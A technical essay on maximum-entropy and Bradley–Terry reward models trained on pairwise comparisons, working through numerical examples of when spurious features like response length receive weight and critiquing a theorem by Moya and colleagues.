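MaxEnt comes with a precise guarantee. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) presents it as a game and credits Flemming Topsøe with the basic result, from 1979. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (Farnia and Tse, 2016) extends it to prediction from inputs, which is the version that applies to comparisons.

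A forecaster states a probability pᵢⱼ for every option in every comparison. An opponent then picks the true choice probabilities qᵢⱼ, and the forecaster pays the expected log loss:

L(q, p) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

The opponent must keep the same prompts and responses, and must also keep the feature averages found in the data:

(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ fₖ(i, j) = Dₖ for every k

Let Γ denote the set of all such q. The theorem is that the MaxEnt model p\* has a smaller worst-case loss over Γ than any other forecast, and that its worst-case loss equals its entropy, H(p\*). The proof below assumes that some finite weights satisfy the constraints.

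Take the MaxEnt forecast first. Its log-probabilities are log p\*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(i, j) − log Zᵢ. Substituting them into the loss gives

L(q, p\*) = (1/N) Σᵢ log Zᵢ − Σₖ wₖ Dₖ

because the opponent has to reproduce each Dₖ. Nothing on the right depends on q, so the loss is the same whatever the opponent does. Since p\* itself belongs to Γ, the common value must be L(p\*, p\*), which is H(p\*).

For any other forecast p, the opponent can choose q = p\*, so the worst-case loss for p is at least L(p\*, p). Expected log loss is lowest only when the forecast equals the true probabilities, so L(p\*, p) is greater than L(p\*, p\*) = H(p\*). Every other forecast therefore has a higher worst-case loss than p\*.

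To see what this protects against, suppose the only constraint is that longer responses win 65 of the hundred comparisons. The table gives the log loss of two models under three sets of outcomes that meet this constraint. The first row is the actual data.

| Longer response wins when A is longer | Longer response wins when A is shorter | Wins for A, the better response | Loss of length-only model | Loss of quality-only model |
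|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 75 | 0.647 | 0.562 |
| 52 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 59 | 0.647 | 0.738 |
| 45 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 45 | 0.647 | 0.892 |

The quality-only model is correct here and does better on the actual data. The length-only model does better in the worst case, because when length is the only constraint, the opponent can make quality irrelevant but cannot change how often longer responses win. The guarantee can therefore favour a model that uses only a spurious feature.

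It also says nothing about what happens when the correlation changes. If the true averages are mₖ instead of Dₖ, the same substitution gives

L(q, p\*) = H(p\*) + Σₖ wₖ (Dₖ − mₖ)

Each weight is therefore the rate at which the loss rises as its feature becomes less common among chosen responses. If longer responses stop winning more often than shorter ones, the length-only model's loss rises from 0.647 to 0.740, above the 0.693 it would get by giving both responses equal probability in every comparison. A reversed correlation raises the loss further. Γ does not include such changes in correlation. It also excludes the new responses that optimising a policy produces, because it holds the inputs fixed.

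Farnia and Tse address one way the averages can be wrong, which is random sampling error in data from the same source. They prove that, if the constraints allow some tolerance, the extra worst-case loss from estimating the averages on a finite sample shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

The guarantee is also specific to log loss. A developer may instead care only about how often the reward model ranks a pair wrongly. For that loss, Farnia and Tse derive a different classifier, which maximises a different kind of entropy. Grünwald and Dawid neither recommend nor criticise MaxEnt as a method of inference, and they warn that minimax reasoning has its own problems.

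### Consistency and counting

In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson argued for the principle without appealing to worst cases. They started from consistency requirements that any method of inference should meet. Solving the same problem twice should give the same answer. Without new information, probabilities shouldn't change. Independent facts about independent systems should lead to the same conclusions whether we process them separately or together. For example, if a reward model's coding comparisons and poetry comparisons have no features in common, fitting them jointly or separately should give the same weights. Shore and Johnson concluded that only maximising Shannon's entropy meets all their requirements.

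Shore and Johnson's proof relies on an assumption that their axioms don't state. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2023) explains that they introduced it when they applied the requirement about independent systems. Jos Uffink showed that the stated axioms allow a family of entropies. *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019) recovers Shannon's by strengthening the requirement to treat disjoint systems as statistically independent. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) recommends other members of the family for strongly correlated systems, where that stronger requirement fails.

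This dispute matters little for spurious features. If the constraint is that longer responses win 65% of comparisons on average, maximising the average of any strictly concave entropy gives the longer response a 65% chance of winning each comparison, because uneven probabilities would lower the average entropy. The axioms specify how to process a constraint once somebody has accepted it.

A counting argument that goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann is easier to picture. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) illustrates it with five dice that add up to 19. The faces 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can occur in 120 orders, but four 4s and a 3 can occur in only five. If all sequences are equally likely, the first set of faces is therefore 24 times as probable as the second. For large numbers, nearly all the sequences that meet a constraint on an average lie close to the MaxEnt distribution.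 Comparisons can be counted in the same way. If A is longer in 80 of 100 comparisons and wins 75 overall, there are about twelve times as many ways for it to win 60 of the 80 and 15 of the other 20 as there are for it to win 64 and 11. With ten times as many comparisons in the same proportions, the ratio is about 40 billion.

The counting argument's weakness is its assumption that all sequences are equally likely before we learn the averages. In the notebook *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), the statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts the argument as a shortcut for calculating probabilities for large samples from a uniform distribution, but rejects it as a general logic of inference. Labellers don't choose uniformly at random, so the argument shows which model is typical of random labels with the right averages, but doesn't establish whether people's choices are typical in that way.

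### Sample averages as constraints

The MaxEnt principle constrains expected values, but a developer has only sample averages. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink (1996) objects to the usual rule of setting expected values equal to sample averages. He finds Jaynes's justification for it unsatisfactory and points out that other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities. In the semicolon example, the usual rule would treat a 60% win rate that arose by chance as a known fact about preferences.

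Caticha concedes the point for small samples. If we know that a feature is relevant but not its expected value, he recommends treating the weight as an unknown with a prior distribution and updating it on the data. The most probable weight then satisfies

Mₖ = Dₖ + (1/N) × (slope of the logarithm of the prior at wₖ)

A prior that peaks at zero has a negative slope at a positive weight, so the model's average falls a little short of the data's. Jaynes left this term out when he defended the usual rule. The correction shrinks as N grows, so the objection to the rule weakens too. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (Foley and Scharfenaker, 2024) also allows constraints to be approximate instead of exact. Either approach helps with semicolons, where the sample average is misleading, but not with length, because longer responses would still win 65% of the time however much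 data came from the same writers.

Shalizi's objection goes further and counts against premise 2 of the hopeful argument. Statisticians have all the individual observations, not just a few averages. If they constrain the model to match everything in the data, it just reproduces the data. If they match only selected averages, they assume that those averages contain everything worth knowing, which excludes every model where they don't. Caticha raises the same problem by noting that anyone who knows the data also knows the averages of their squares, their cubes and every other function, and that entropy gives no reason to prefer one of these averages to another. So although a MaxEnt model adds no assumptions beyond its constraints, choosing those constraints is itself a substantial assumption.

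### Dependence on description

The answer also depends on how we describe the possibilities. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, give the example of an object about which we know nothing. If we distinguish only between colourful and not colourful, MaxEnt assigns probability 1/2 to colourful. If "colourful" means red, blue or green, and each may be present or absent, seven of the eight combinations are colourful, and the probability becomes 7/8. The same problem arises in comparisons. With no constraints and only the outcomes "A better" and "B better", MaxEnt assigns probability 1/2 to A being better. If we split "A better" into "A much better" and "A slightly better" but leave "B better" whole, that probability rises to 2/3.

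Changing how a feature is measured can change a fitted model too. Suppose the longer response is 100 words longer in half the comparisons, where it wins 80% of the time, and 300 words longer in the other half, where it wins 60%. If the feature records only which response is longer, MaxEnt predicts that the longer one wins 70% of the time in both halves. If the feature is the number of words, MaxEnt predicts 56% for the 100-word gap and 68% for the 300-word gap, which reverses the pattern in the data. Each model has the highest entropy possible while matching the data on its own feature.

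Halpern and Koller prove that any method that ignores irrelevant information and never depends on how a problem is described can do essentially nothing beyond logical deduction. It couldn't even assume by default that two unrelated facts are independent. They don't regard dependence on the description as a defect peculiar to MaxEnt. To reach any useful conclusion, a method has to treat the choice of description as information.

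In one proposed compromise, the user specifies which changes of description shouldn't matter, and the method gives the same answers under those changes. For a reward model, the user might specify that padding a response leaves its quality unchanged. But the developer has to supply that judgement about length.

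## When a correlated feature receives zero weight

MaxEnt gives a correlated feature, such as length, zero weight if the other features already account for the correlation. This is one argument for developers who would rather not decide by hand whether length should count.

### Redundant constraints

If a MaxEnt model fitted on the core features alone gives another feature the same average as it has in the data, adding that feature's constraint doesn't change the model. The model already has the greatest entropy of all models that meet the core constraints. It also meets the new constraint, which can only rule out other models. It is therefore still the MaxEnt model, with a weight of zero on the new feature.

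The converse also holds. A model with zero weight on length is just the model without length, and it can satisfy the length constraint only if the core features get the average right by themselves. For comparisons, the exact condition is

(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ − P(A wins comparison i)] dᵢ = 0

where yᵢ is 1 if A won and 0 otherwise, dᵢ is the difference in the new feature, and the probabilities come from the core-only model. The bracket is the residual, the part of each choice that the core features failed to predict. If the average is positive, the new feature gets a positive weight, because log loss is convex and falls as the weight moves up from zero.

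Based on quality alone, A has a 75% chance of winning each of the 100 comparisons, which is enough to calculate how often the longer response should win.

| | Comparisons | Longer response wins, predicted from quality | Longer response wins, data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is longer | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| A is shorter | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 65 | 65 |

The constraint on length is redundant, so in a model with both features, the weight on quality stays at 1.10 and the weight on length is zero, compared with 0.62 in the length-only model. The maximum entropy stays at 0.562. In statistical terms, the regression controls for quality.

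Real samples rarely match this exactly. If A had won 61 of the 80 comparisons and 14 of the 20, length would get a weight of 0.16 instead of zero. More data does help here, because the typical size of this error falls from 0.29 with 100 comparisons to 0.03 with 10,000.

With unlimited data, the result holds generally if people's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model on the core features, the reward model contains exact measurements of all those features, and nothing else about a pair gives further information about the choice. A model fitted to the core features alone then gives the true probability of every choice, so the constraints on length, lists and semicolons are redundant, however strongly these features correlate with quality.

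The correlation can't be perfect, though. If A were longer in all 100 comparisons, the data would determine only the sum of the two weights, 1.10, and gradient ascent from zero would give each feature a weight of 0.55. One of the reward-learning examples in Moya and colleagues has this problem because its spurious feature changes only when one of the core features changes, and by the same amount.

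### A core feature left out

The simplest way to break the condition is to omit quality altogether, as the length-only model did. Omitting one core feature out of several has a similar effect. Suppose labellers care equally about correctness and completeness, with a weight of 1 on each. In every pair one response is more correct and one is more complete, and these are unrelated. The longer response is the more complete one 80% of the time. With all three features in the model, length gets zero. If the model lacks completeness, length gets 0.55, and the weight on correctness drops to 0.86. (Correctness loses weight although it is unrelated to the missing feature, because unexplained variation pulls the average win rates towards one half.)

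Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that leaving out any factor that influences the reward will cause it. They formally assume latent sufficiency, which means that the model's features capture everything about the texts that affects the reward. This is a demanding assumption for text, because nobody has a complete list of what makes an explanation good. In simulated robot tasks, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* found that hiding features that the true reward depended on could make misidentification worse.

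### Quality measured with error

A reward model can include a core feature and still give weight to spurious features, because it doesn't observe correctness directly. At best, the network computes something that usually tracks correctness.

Suppose this measure and length each pick out the better response 80% of the time, with independent errors. People still choose the better response 75% of the time and ignore length. Of 100 comparisons, the measure and length point to the same response in 68. That response is truly better in 64 of them, so people choose it 64 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.25 = 49 times. In the other 32 comparisons, the measure and length point to different responses, which are equally likely to be better, so people choose the one favored by the measure 16 times and the one favored by length 16 times.

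Take measured quality alone first. The response it favours wins 49 + 16 = 65 times, which gives a weight of 0.62. That model predicts that the longer response wins 68 × 0.65 + 32 × 0.35 = 55.4 times. In the data it wins 65 times. The constraint isn't redundant, and with both features the model has to satisfy

σ(w_quality + w_length) = 49/68 and σ(w_quality − w_length) = 1/2

The second equation makes the weights equal, and the first makes each 0.47. Length now has the same weight as measured quality, even though length influenced nobody.

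This is the best possible prediction given what the model can observe. Length is a second, equally reliable indicator of a quality that the model can't see, and ignoring it would raise the log loss from 0.625 to 0.647. Problems start when length stops being a reliable indicator. In the table, the trained weights stay fixed and only how often length agrees with true quality changes. Accuracy is the share of people's choices that the model matches, with equal scores counted as half right.

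| Length agrees with true quality | Accuracy, both features | Log loss, both features | Accuracy, measured quality alone | Log loss, measured quality alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (training) | 65% | 0.625 | 65% | 0.647 |
| 50% | 57.5% | 0.676 | 65% | 0.647 |
| 20% (reversed) | 50% | 0.728 | 65% | 0.647 |

Under reversal, the model's accuracy is no better than chance. Measured quality and length now favor different responses in 68 of the 100 comparisons, and because they have equal weights, their effects cancel. The response with the higher measured quality wins 72% of these comparisons, so measured quality could still improve the model's decisions, but the model's scores no longer reflect it. Both models have 65% held-out accuracy on the training distribution, so that measure wouldn't reveal the difference between them.

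A better measure of quality lowers the weight on length, but slowly. The other figures are the same as before.

| Measured quality is right | Weight on measured quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 0 | 0.62 |
| 80% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 1.04 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 1.10 | 0 |

The correlated feature's weight is exactly zero only when the measure is perfect. Imperfect measurement seems to me the most important failure for real reward models, though at 99% accuracy the remaining weight is small enough to matter mainly under hard optimisation.

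### Labellers who favour length, and features that follow the choice

If labellers themselves favour length, the condition fails even with perfect measurement. Suppose A, the better response, wins 64 of the 80 comparisons where it is longer and 12 of the 20 where it is shorter. A wins 76 in total, so the quality-only model gives it a 76% chance in every comparison and predicts 65.6 wins for the longer response, which actually wins 72. When the model includes both features, quality gets a weight of 0.90 and length 0.49. More data wouldn't change these weights, because the labellers are biased towards length.

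A feature can also depend on the choice itself. For example, developers might expand most winning answers after the vote and store the expanded versions, so that the stored winner is the longer response 80% of the time. The added length can't have influenced the vote, but it carries information that quality doesn't about whether the labeller chose the better response, which happens 75% of the time. With quality measured perfectly, the weights are ln 3 = 1.10 on quality and ln 4 = 1.39 on length, so the model follows length whenever the two conflict. It is right 80% of the time in training but only 20% of the time if the link between length and winning reverses, while a quality-only model would stay at 75%.

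*Freeze then Train* (2022) studies this arrangement for regression: labels depend on core features plus noise, and spurious features depend on the labels plus noise of their own. In the simplest version, with one feature of each kind and the spurious feature equal to the label plus noise, least squares gives the spurious feature a weight of

core noise variance / (core noise variance + spurious noise variance)

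If the spurious noise has three times the variance of the core noise, the weight on the spurious feature is 1/4. If the core features determined the label exactly, that weight would be zero. This fits the paper's broader conclusion that ordinary training reliably learns usable core features only when the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise. Human choices between two decent answers are noisy, so a feature that leaked the outcome would predict those choices well compared with answer quality.

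### Utility that is not linear in the core features

The reward model can also have the right features in the wrong form. Suppose a response can contain zero, one or two worked examples. Readers value the first example, so they prefer a response with one example to a response with none 90% of the time. The second example adds nothing, so they prefer a response with two examples to a response with one half the time. In 100 comparisons of each type, the response with more examples is also the longer one in 80 of the one-versus-none comparisons and 50 of the two-versus-one comparisons.

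When a model's only core feature is the number of examples, that feature differs by 1 in every pair, so the model always gives the response with more examples a 70% chance of winning. It predicts 112 wins for the longer response, but the data contain 124. Length gets a weight of 0.31 because it helps distinguish the pairs where the extra example matters from the pairs where it doesn't. Replacing the count with two features, one for having a first example and one for having a second, raises the prediction to 124 and returns the weight on length to zero.

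The same problem arises when a feature has an ideal amount. If the reward for conciseness peaks at some level, as in the summarisation example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, a single weight can't represent it, and other features that correlate with the part it misses will receive some weight.

A neural network could learn the curve itself if the data covered it. In one simulated task in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, a robot learns to feed a person with a spoon. The reward should depend on the distance between spoon and mouth, but in nearly all the training examples the spoon approaches from the front, where the signed difference in position predicts the preferences about as well as the distance does. The learned reward relied on the signed difference, so it kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the head. It classified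 97.6% of test comparisons correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, against 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. The network could have represented an absolute value, but it had too few comparisons from behind the head to learn one, so a more flexible form would not have been enough.

### A theorem that spurious weights are generic

Theorem 4.1, the main theoretical result in Moya and colleagues, seems to contradict the 100-comparison example. According to the theorem, a spurious feature "generically" has a nonzero weight, even with unlimited data, if it differs on average between chosen and rejected responses or correlates with a core feature.

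The theorem works with chosen-minus-rejected feature differences. Let μ_c and μ_s be their averages for the core and spurious features, and let V be the matrix of average products of these differences, divided into blocks V_cc, V_cs, V_sc and V_ss. The proof assumes that score differences stay small, which allows it to replace the logistic curve σ(z) by the straight line 1/2 + z/4. (The error is below 0.02 for z between −1 and 1.) Setting the gradient to zero then gives a set of linear equations:

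V_cc w_c + V_cs w_s = 2μ_c

V_sc w_c + V_ss w_s = 2μ_s

Their solution for the spurious weights is

w_s = 2 V_ss⁻¹ [(I + V_sc T⁻¹ V_cs V_ss⁻¹) μ_s − V_sc T⁻¹ μ_c], with T = V_cc − V_cs V_ss⁻¹ V_sc

This version is for an ordinary reward model; direct preference optimisation adds a scaling constant and measures weights from the starting policy. Moya and colleagues call the μ_s term mean bias, which is the direct effect of the spurious feature being more common in chosen responses. They call the μ_c term correlation leakage and describe it as weight meant for core features passing into spurious ones, which can happen even when μ_s is zero.

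With one feature of each kind and every difference equal to 1 or −1, the formula reduces to

w_s = 2μ_s / (1 − c²) − 2cμ_c / (1 − c²)

where c is the average product of the two differences. In the 100 comparisons, the better response wins 75 and loses 25, so μ_c = 0.5. The longer wins 65 and loses 35, so μ_s = 0.3. Quality and length agree in 80 pairs and disagree in 20, so c = 0.6. Mean bias is 0.6/0.64 = 0.94, leakage is −0.6/0.64 = −0.94, and the weight is zero. The other examples with a core feature and ±1 differences leave a remainder.

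| Example | Mean bias | Leakage | Weight on length, straight-line formula | Weight on length, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality measured exactly | 0.94 | −0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality measured with 80% accuracy | 0.69 | −0.25 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Labellers favour length | 1.38 | −0.98 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Length follows the choice | 1.32 | −0.33 | 0.99 | 1.39 |

The leakage term is negative in every row, so "leakage" is a misleading name here. When a spurious feature is correlated with quality and higher quality is preferred, the term subtracts weight from the spurious feature. It controls for quality, and the spurious weight is what remains after the subtraction.

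### What "generically" leaves out

Moya and colleagues acknowledge that the two terms can cancel. "Generically" means outside a set of problems of measure zero, so if μ and V are drawn at random, the probability of exact cancellation is zero. The proof is correct in that sense, but μ and V depend on people's choices, which aren't random draws.

An equivalent form of the solution makes the condition for cancellation easier to see:

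w_s = 2 (V_ss − V_sc V_cc⁻¹ V_cs)⁻¹ (μ_s − V_sc V_cc⁻¹ μ_c)

The spurious weights are zero when μ_s = V_sc V_cc⁻¹ μ_c, that is, when the core features predict the whole average difference in the spurious features. This is the linear version of the redundancy condition.

Now suppose that choices follow a Bradley–Terry model on core features the reward model can see, with true weights w\*. Take a pair with feature difference d, A minus B, whose core part is d_c, and write u for the true score difference w\* · d_c. The chosen-minus-rejected difference is d with probability σ(u) and −d otherwise, so its average is (2σ(u) − 1)d, or about (u/2)d when u is small. Averaging over pairs gives

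μ_c = ½ V_cc w\* and μ_s = ½ V_sc w\*

so μ_s = V_sc V_cc⁻¹ μ_c, and the terms cancel for every choice of w\* and every correlation short of a perfect one. The supposed coincidence is what the standard model of choice predicts. For larger scores the exact loss gives the same answer without any approximation, because log loss is lowest at the true probabilities and those put no weight on the spurious features.

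The paper replies that its theory doesn't need Bradley–Terry labellers and "depends only on feature-difference statistics". The algebra does hold for any μ and V, but it doesn't determine which values occur in practice, and the claim that spurious weights are to be expected depends on those values.

A companion post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (2026), makes a stronger claim. It concludes that the model will put weight on spurious features even when the developer's utility is linear, correlations are imperfect, labels never point the wrong way and data is unlimited, assuming that weights change little in training. But the formula doesn't always give that result. If the better response won all 100 comparisons, the longer one would win 80, so μ_c = 1, μ_s = 0.6 and c = 0.6, and the weight on length would again be zero.

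The post's conclusion does hold in many other cases with perfect labels. Let the quality gap be 1 in half the pairs and 3 in the rest, with the better response always winning and length agreeing with quality 80% of the time at both gaps. The formula now gives length a weight of 0.34. A straight line can't reproduce choices that are equally certain at both gaps, and length makes up part of the shortfall, as it did with the worked examples. (Perfect labels also make the data separable, so no finite weights minimise the actual loss and the formula can describe only an early stage of training.)

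The theorem identifies the right quantity, the part of μ_s that the core features leave unexplained. I would drop "generically" and explain why that part should be non-zero. For text this is usually easy, since omitted qualities, rough measurement and labellers' tastes are all common causes.

### Where the spurious features come from in the experiments

Moya and colleagues test the theorem on linear models with five core and five spurious features, 10,000 comparisons and 30 random seeds. They generate the data in three ways that differ on this point.

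The no_BT setting has no labellers. The chosen-minus-rejected differences come directly from a Gaussian distribution with a non-zero mean, so the experimenters set μ_s by hand. During training, the spurious weights approach the values that the formula predicts. Despite the setting's name, these data have a Bradley–Terry form. If the Gaussian has mean μ and covariance C, the log-odds of a difference d over −d are 2μᵀC⁻¹d, the same as for labellers with weights 2C⁻¹μ. Those weights are non-zero on the spurious features unless the terms in C⁻¹μ happen to cancel.

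In BT_full, the labellers explicitly put weight on the spurious features. The features are independent of one another, so the spurious ones don't correlate with quality, and the model learns an annotator bias from the labellers' own preferences.

BT_causal matches the usual worry that spurious features correlate with core features while labellers respond only to the core ones. With unlimited data, the spurious weights should be zero. In the experiment, their overall size rises, overshoots, drifts downward and is still above the predicted value after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute this to scores growing too large for the straight-line approximation, but unfinished training would produce the same pattern. In the 100 comparisons, gradient ascent from zero with a step equal to the gradient first raises the weight on length, because longer responses win more often and the weight on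 quality hasn't yet grown enough to account for those wins. The weight on length reaches 0.27 after four steps, then falls to 0.21 after ten, about 0.1 after twenty and about 0.01 after fifty, so stopping early would leave a weight that complete training removes.

In a separate linear experiment with a correlation of 0.75, the labels depend only on core features, and the spurious features change sign at test time. As the training set grows from 200 to 50,000 comparisons, accuracy on the sign-flipped test data levels off just below 50%. Correlation with visible core features can't explain this plateau by itself, because with more data the spurious weights would shrink to zero and accuracy would recover.

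One possible explanation is the experiment's cap on the overall size of the weights. A model that can't make its core weights large enough benefits from spreading weight over correlated features. But if each spurious feature is a partner of one core feature, it gets at most 0.75 of its partner's weight, even under the tightest cap. After the sign change, such a model would still pick the better response about 73% of the time. Accuracy below 50% would require something more, such as several spurious features that all track overall quality under a tight cap, or spurious features generated from the labels. In the paper's general description of its linear data, the labels depend on all the features, which would be another explanation. The plateau shows that more data from the same source didn't help, but several of these mechanisms could produce it.

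The neural-network experiment, in which accuracy under reversal stayed near 25%, is easier to explain. Its labels depend on a hidden quality. The core features measure that quality with noise as large as the quality's own spread, while one spurious feature tracks it with a coefficient of 6 and noise of only 0.15. As in the noisy-quality example, but to a greater degree, the spurious feature measures the quality more precisely than any single core feature does, so a model that minimises log loss will rely on it.

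## When the comparisons can be fitted perfectly

In the 100 comparisons, the weight on quality settled at 1.10 because the worse response sometimes won. Data are separable if some set of weights ranks every chosen response above the rejected one. When they are separable, only one set of choice probabilities on the training data satisfies the feature constraints, so maximising entropy cannot narrow the options further, and the weight on length depends on the training algorithm.

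### Why no entropy is left

Orient every comparison towards its winner. Let dᵢ be the feature differences in comparison i, chosen minus rejected, and let pᵢ be the model's probability for the choice people made. The data contain the winner's features with certainty, while the model expects them with probability pᵢ and the loser's with probability 1 − pᵢ. Matching the averages therefore requires, for every feature,

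Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) dᵢ = 0

Now take weights v that separate the data, so that the score difference v · dᵢ is positive in every comparison. Multiply each feature's equation by its weight in v and add them up:

Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)(v · dᵢ) = 0

No term in this sum can be negative, so every term is zero. Since v · dᵢ is positive, pᵢ must be 1 in every comparison, and the entropy is zero. The logistic function is below 1 for every finite score difference, so no finite weights satisfy the constraints. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) uses the same multiplication to prove that the gradient of the log loss is never zero at finite weights, so gradient descent keeps increasing the weights.

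Two comparisons show this. In the first, the winner is two points more correct than the loser and one point less complete. In the second, it is one point less correct and two points more complete. With correctness as the only feature, the constraint on the winners' probabilities is 2(1 − p₁) = 1 − p₂, and the MaxEnt weight of 0.42 gives p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.40. Adding completeness adds the constraint 2(1 − p₂) = 1 − p₁, and both equations hold only if p₁ and p₂ are 1. The weight on correctness can be anything strictly between half and twice the weight on completeness, because both probabilities approach 1 as the weights grow in any such ratio.

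The same freedom applies to spurious features. If quality alone separates the data, the constraint on length is redundant, but the weight on length no longer has to be zero. It can grow along with the weight on quality without changing the limiting probabilities.

Training data are often separable when the model is large. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that they are separable with high probability when features far outnumber examples. If the feature differences are linearly independent, we can find weights that score every winner exactly 1 above its loser, even if the winners were chosen at random. A reward model's last layer has thousands of features, which training can also adjust, so the model can easily separate a few thousand comparisons.

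A single comparison can cause the same problem even when the data as a whole aren't separable. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between the first and second responses but only one between the first and third. The third response wins that comparison with probability 0.27, and the fitted model then scores it infinitely far above the first. A feature that differs in only one comparison has the same effect, because its constraint forces the model to be certain about that choice.

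### What determines the weights instead

Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the log loss moves the weights towards the direction with the largest margin. The margin is the smallest score difference in the training data divided by the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). After t steps, the weights are approximately ŵ log t, where ŵ points in the largest-margin direction and is the shortest weight vector that gives every winner a lead of at least 1. In the example with correctness and completeness, ŵ gives the two features equal weight.

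This happens because, once a winner is well ahead, its comparison contributes to the loss gradient roughly in proportion to exp(−score difference). As the weights grow, the comparisons with the smallest leads therefore account for nearly all of the gradient. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to linear networks of any depth. *Position* (2026) describes a similar result by Lyu and Li for a class of non-linear deep networks.

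Other algorithms lead to other separators. Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam maximises the margin relative to the largest single weight, rather than the Euclidean norm of the weight vector. Suppose there is only one comparison, and its winner is ahead by 3 on quality and 1 on length. Starting from zero, gradient descent gives length a third as much weight as quality, while Adam gives them equal weight. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that with one example per step, Adam's separator can depend on the data and may even match gradient descent's.

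The units used to measure a feature also matter. When the MaxEnt weights are finite, measuring length in units a tenth as large divides its weight by ten and leaves every prediction unchanged. On the single separable comparison, however, the same change raises the winner's lead on length from 1 to 10, and gradient descent then gives length more than three times the weight of quality.

### Length alongside a perfect core feature

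Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, study a case with one core feature, which predicts every label, and one spurious feature. Applied to comparisons between responses, the core feature is quality and the spurious one is length. The better response always wins, and it is longer in a share p of comparisons and shorter in the rest. Any weight on length reduces the winner's lead in one of these two groups, so the largest-margin separator gives length zero weight.

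Gradient descent approaches that separator extremely slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues replace log loss with exponential loss, exp(−score difference), which behaves similarly but has an exact solution. With very small steps from zero, the weights after training time t (the step size times the number of steps) satisfy

w_quality + w_length = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_quality − w_length = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

The table applies these equations to the earlier 100 comparisons, except that the better response now wins all of them. The better response is longer in 80 of them, so p = 0.8.

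| Training time | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Length weight ÷ quality weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 4.40 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 6.69 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.59 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

The weight on length keeps rising towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or 0.69, and shrinks only relative to the weight on quality. Reducing that ratio to 1% would take a training time of about 10³⁰. The model gives the longer of two equally good responses 2-to-1 odds of winning, and optimising a policy against the model would amplify that preference. Length can also outweigh small differences in quality. At a training time of 1,000, a response with a tenth of the usual quality advantage still scores lower than a longer one.

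In this example, the model keeps more weight on length when the labels are perfectly consistent than when they are noisy. It gains this weight in the first steps of gradient descent, when every comparison counts about equally and longer responses win more often. Later steps could correct this, but by then the model predicts every choice confidently and the gradients are tiny. When the better response won only 75 of the 100 comparisons, the model kept making errors, so the gradient stayed large enough to remove nearly all the weight on length.

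The largest-margin separator can itself rely on length if the winner's lead in quality varies. Suppose the winner leads by 1 on quality when it is longer, and by 3 when it is shorter. The separator minimises w_quality² + w_length² subject to

w_quality + w_length ≥ 1 and 3w_quality − w_length ≥ 1

The solution gives quality and length a weight of 0.5 each, for a sum of squares of 0.5. Using quality alone requires a weight of 1, which gives a sum of squares of 1. Length helps with the close comparisons, and in the others the difference in quality is large enough to make up for what length subtracts. If a new pair has a quality difference of 0.9 and the better response is shorter, this model picks the worse one.

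Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew and prove that it occurs more generally. Their theorem compares the weights needed to separate all the data with those needed to separate only the minority of examples where the spurious feature points the wrong way. If the minority can be separated with much smaller weights, the largest-margin separator must use the spurious feature. They expect this to be common because the required weights grew with the number of examples in their image data, probably since a larger sample contains more hard cases. For example, if the better response is longer in 80 comparisons and shorter in 20, the hardest comparison is more likely to be among the 80.

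To separate the slow correction from this geometric effect, they trained neural networks on images with an added spurious feature. They duplicated the images in which the feature matched the label until those images outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplicates don't change the largest-margin separator, but these networks still relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained on balanced data.

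*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a more severe failure in a linear model with 300 features, trained on 1,000 examples. One feature always gave the correct label, and a spurious feature ten times as large matched the label 90% of the time. The rest were noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly but got under 40% right when the spurious correlation was reversed. It had used the spurious feature for most training examples and the noise features to fit the exceptions. High training accuracy on comparisons where the shorter response won therefore doesn't prove that a reward model has learned what made those responses better.

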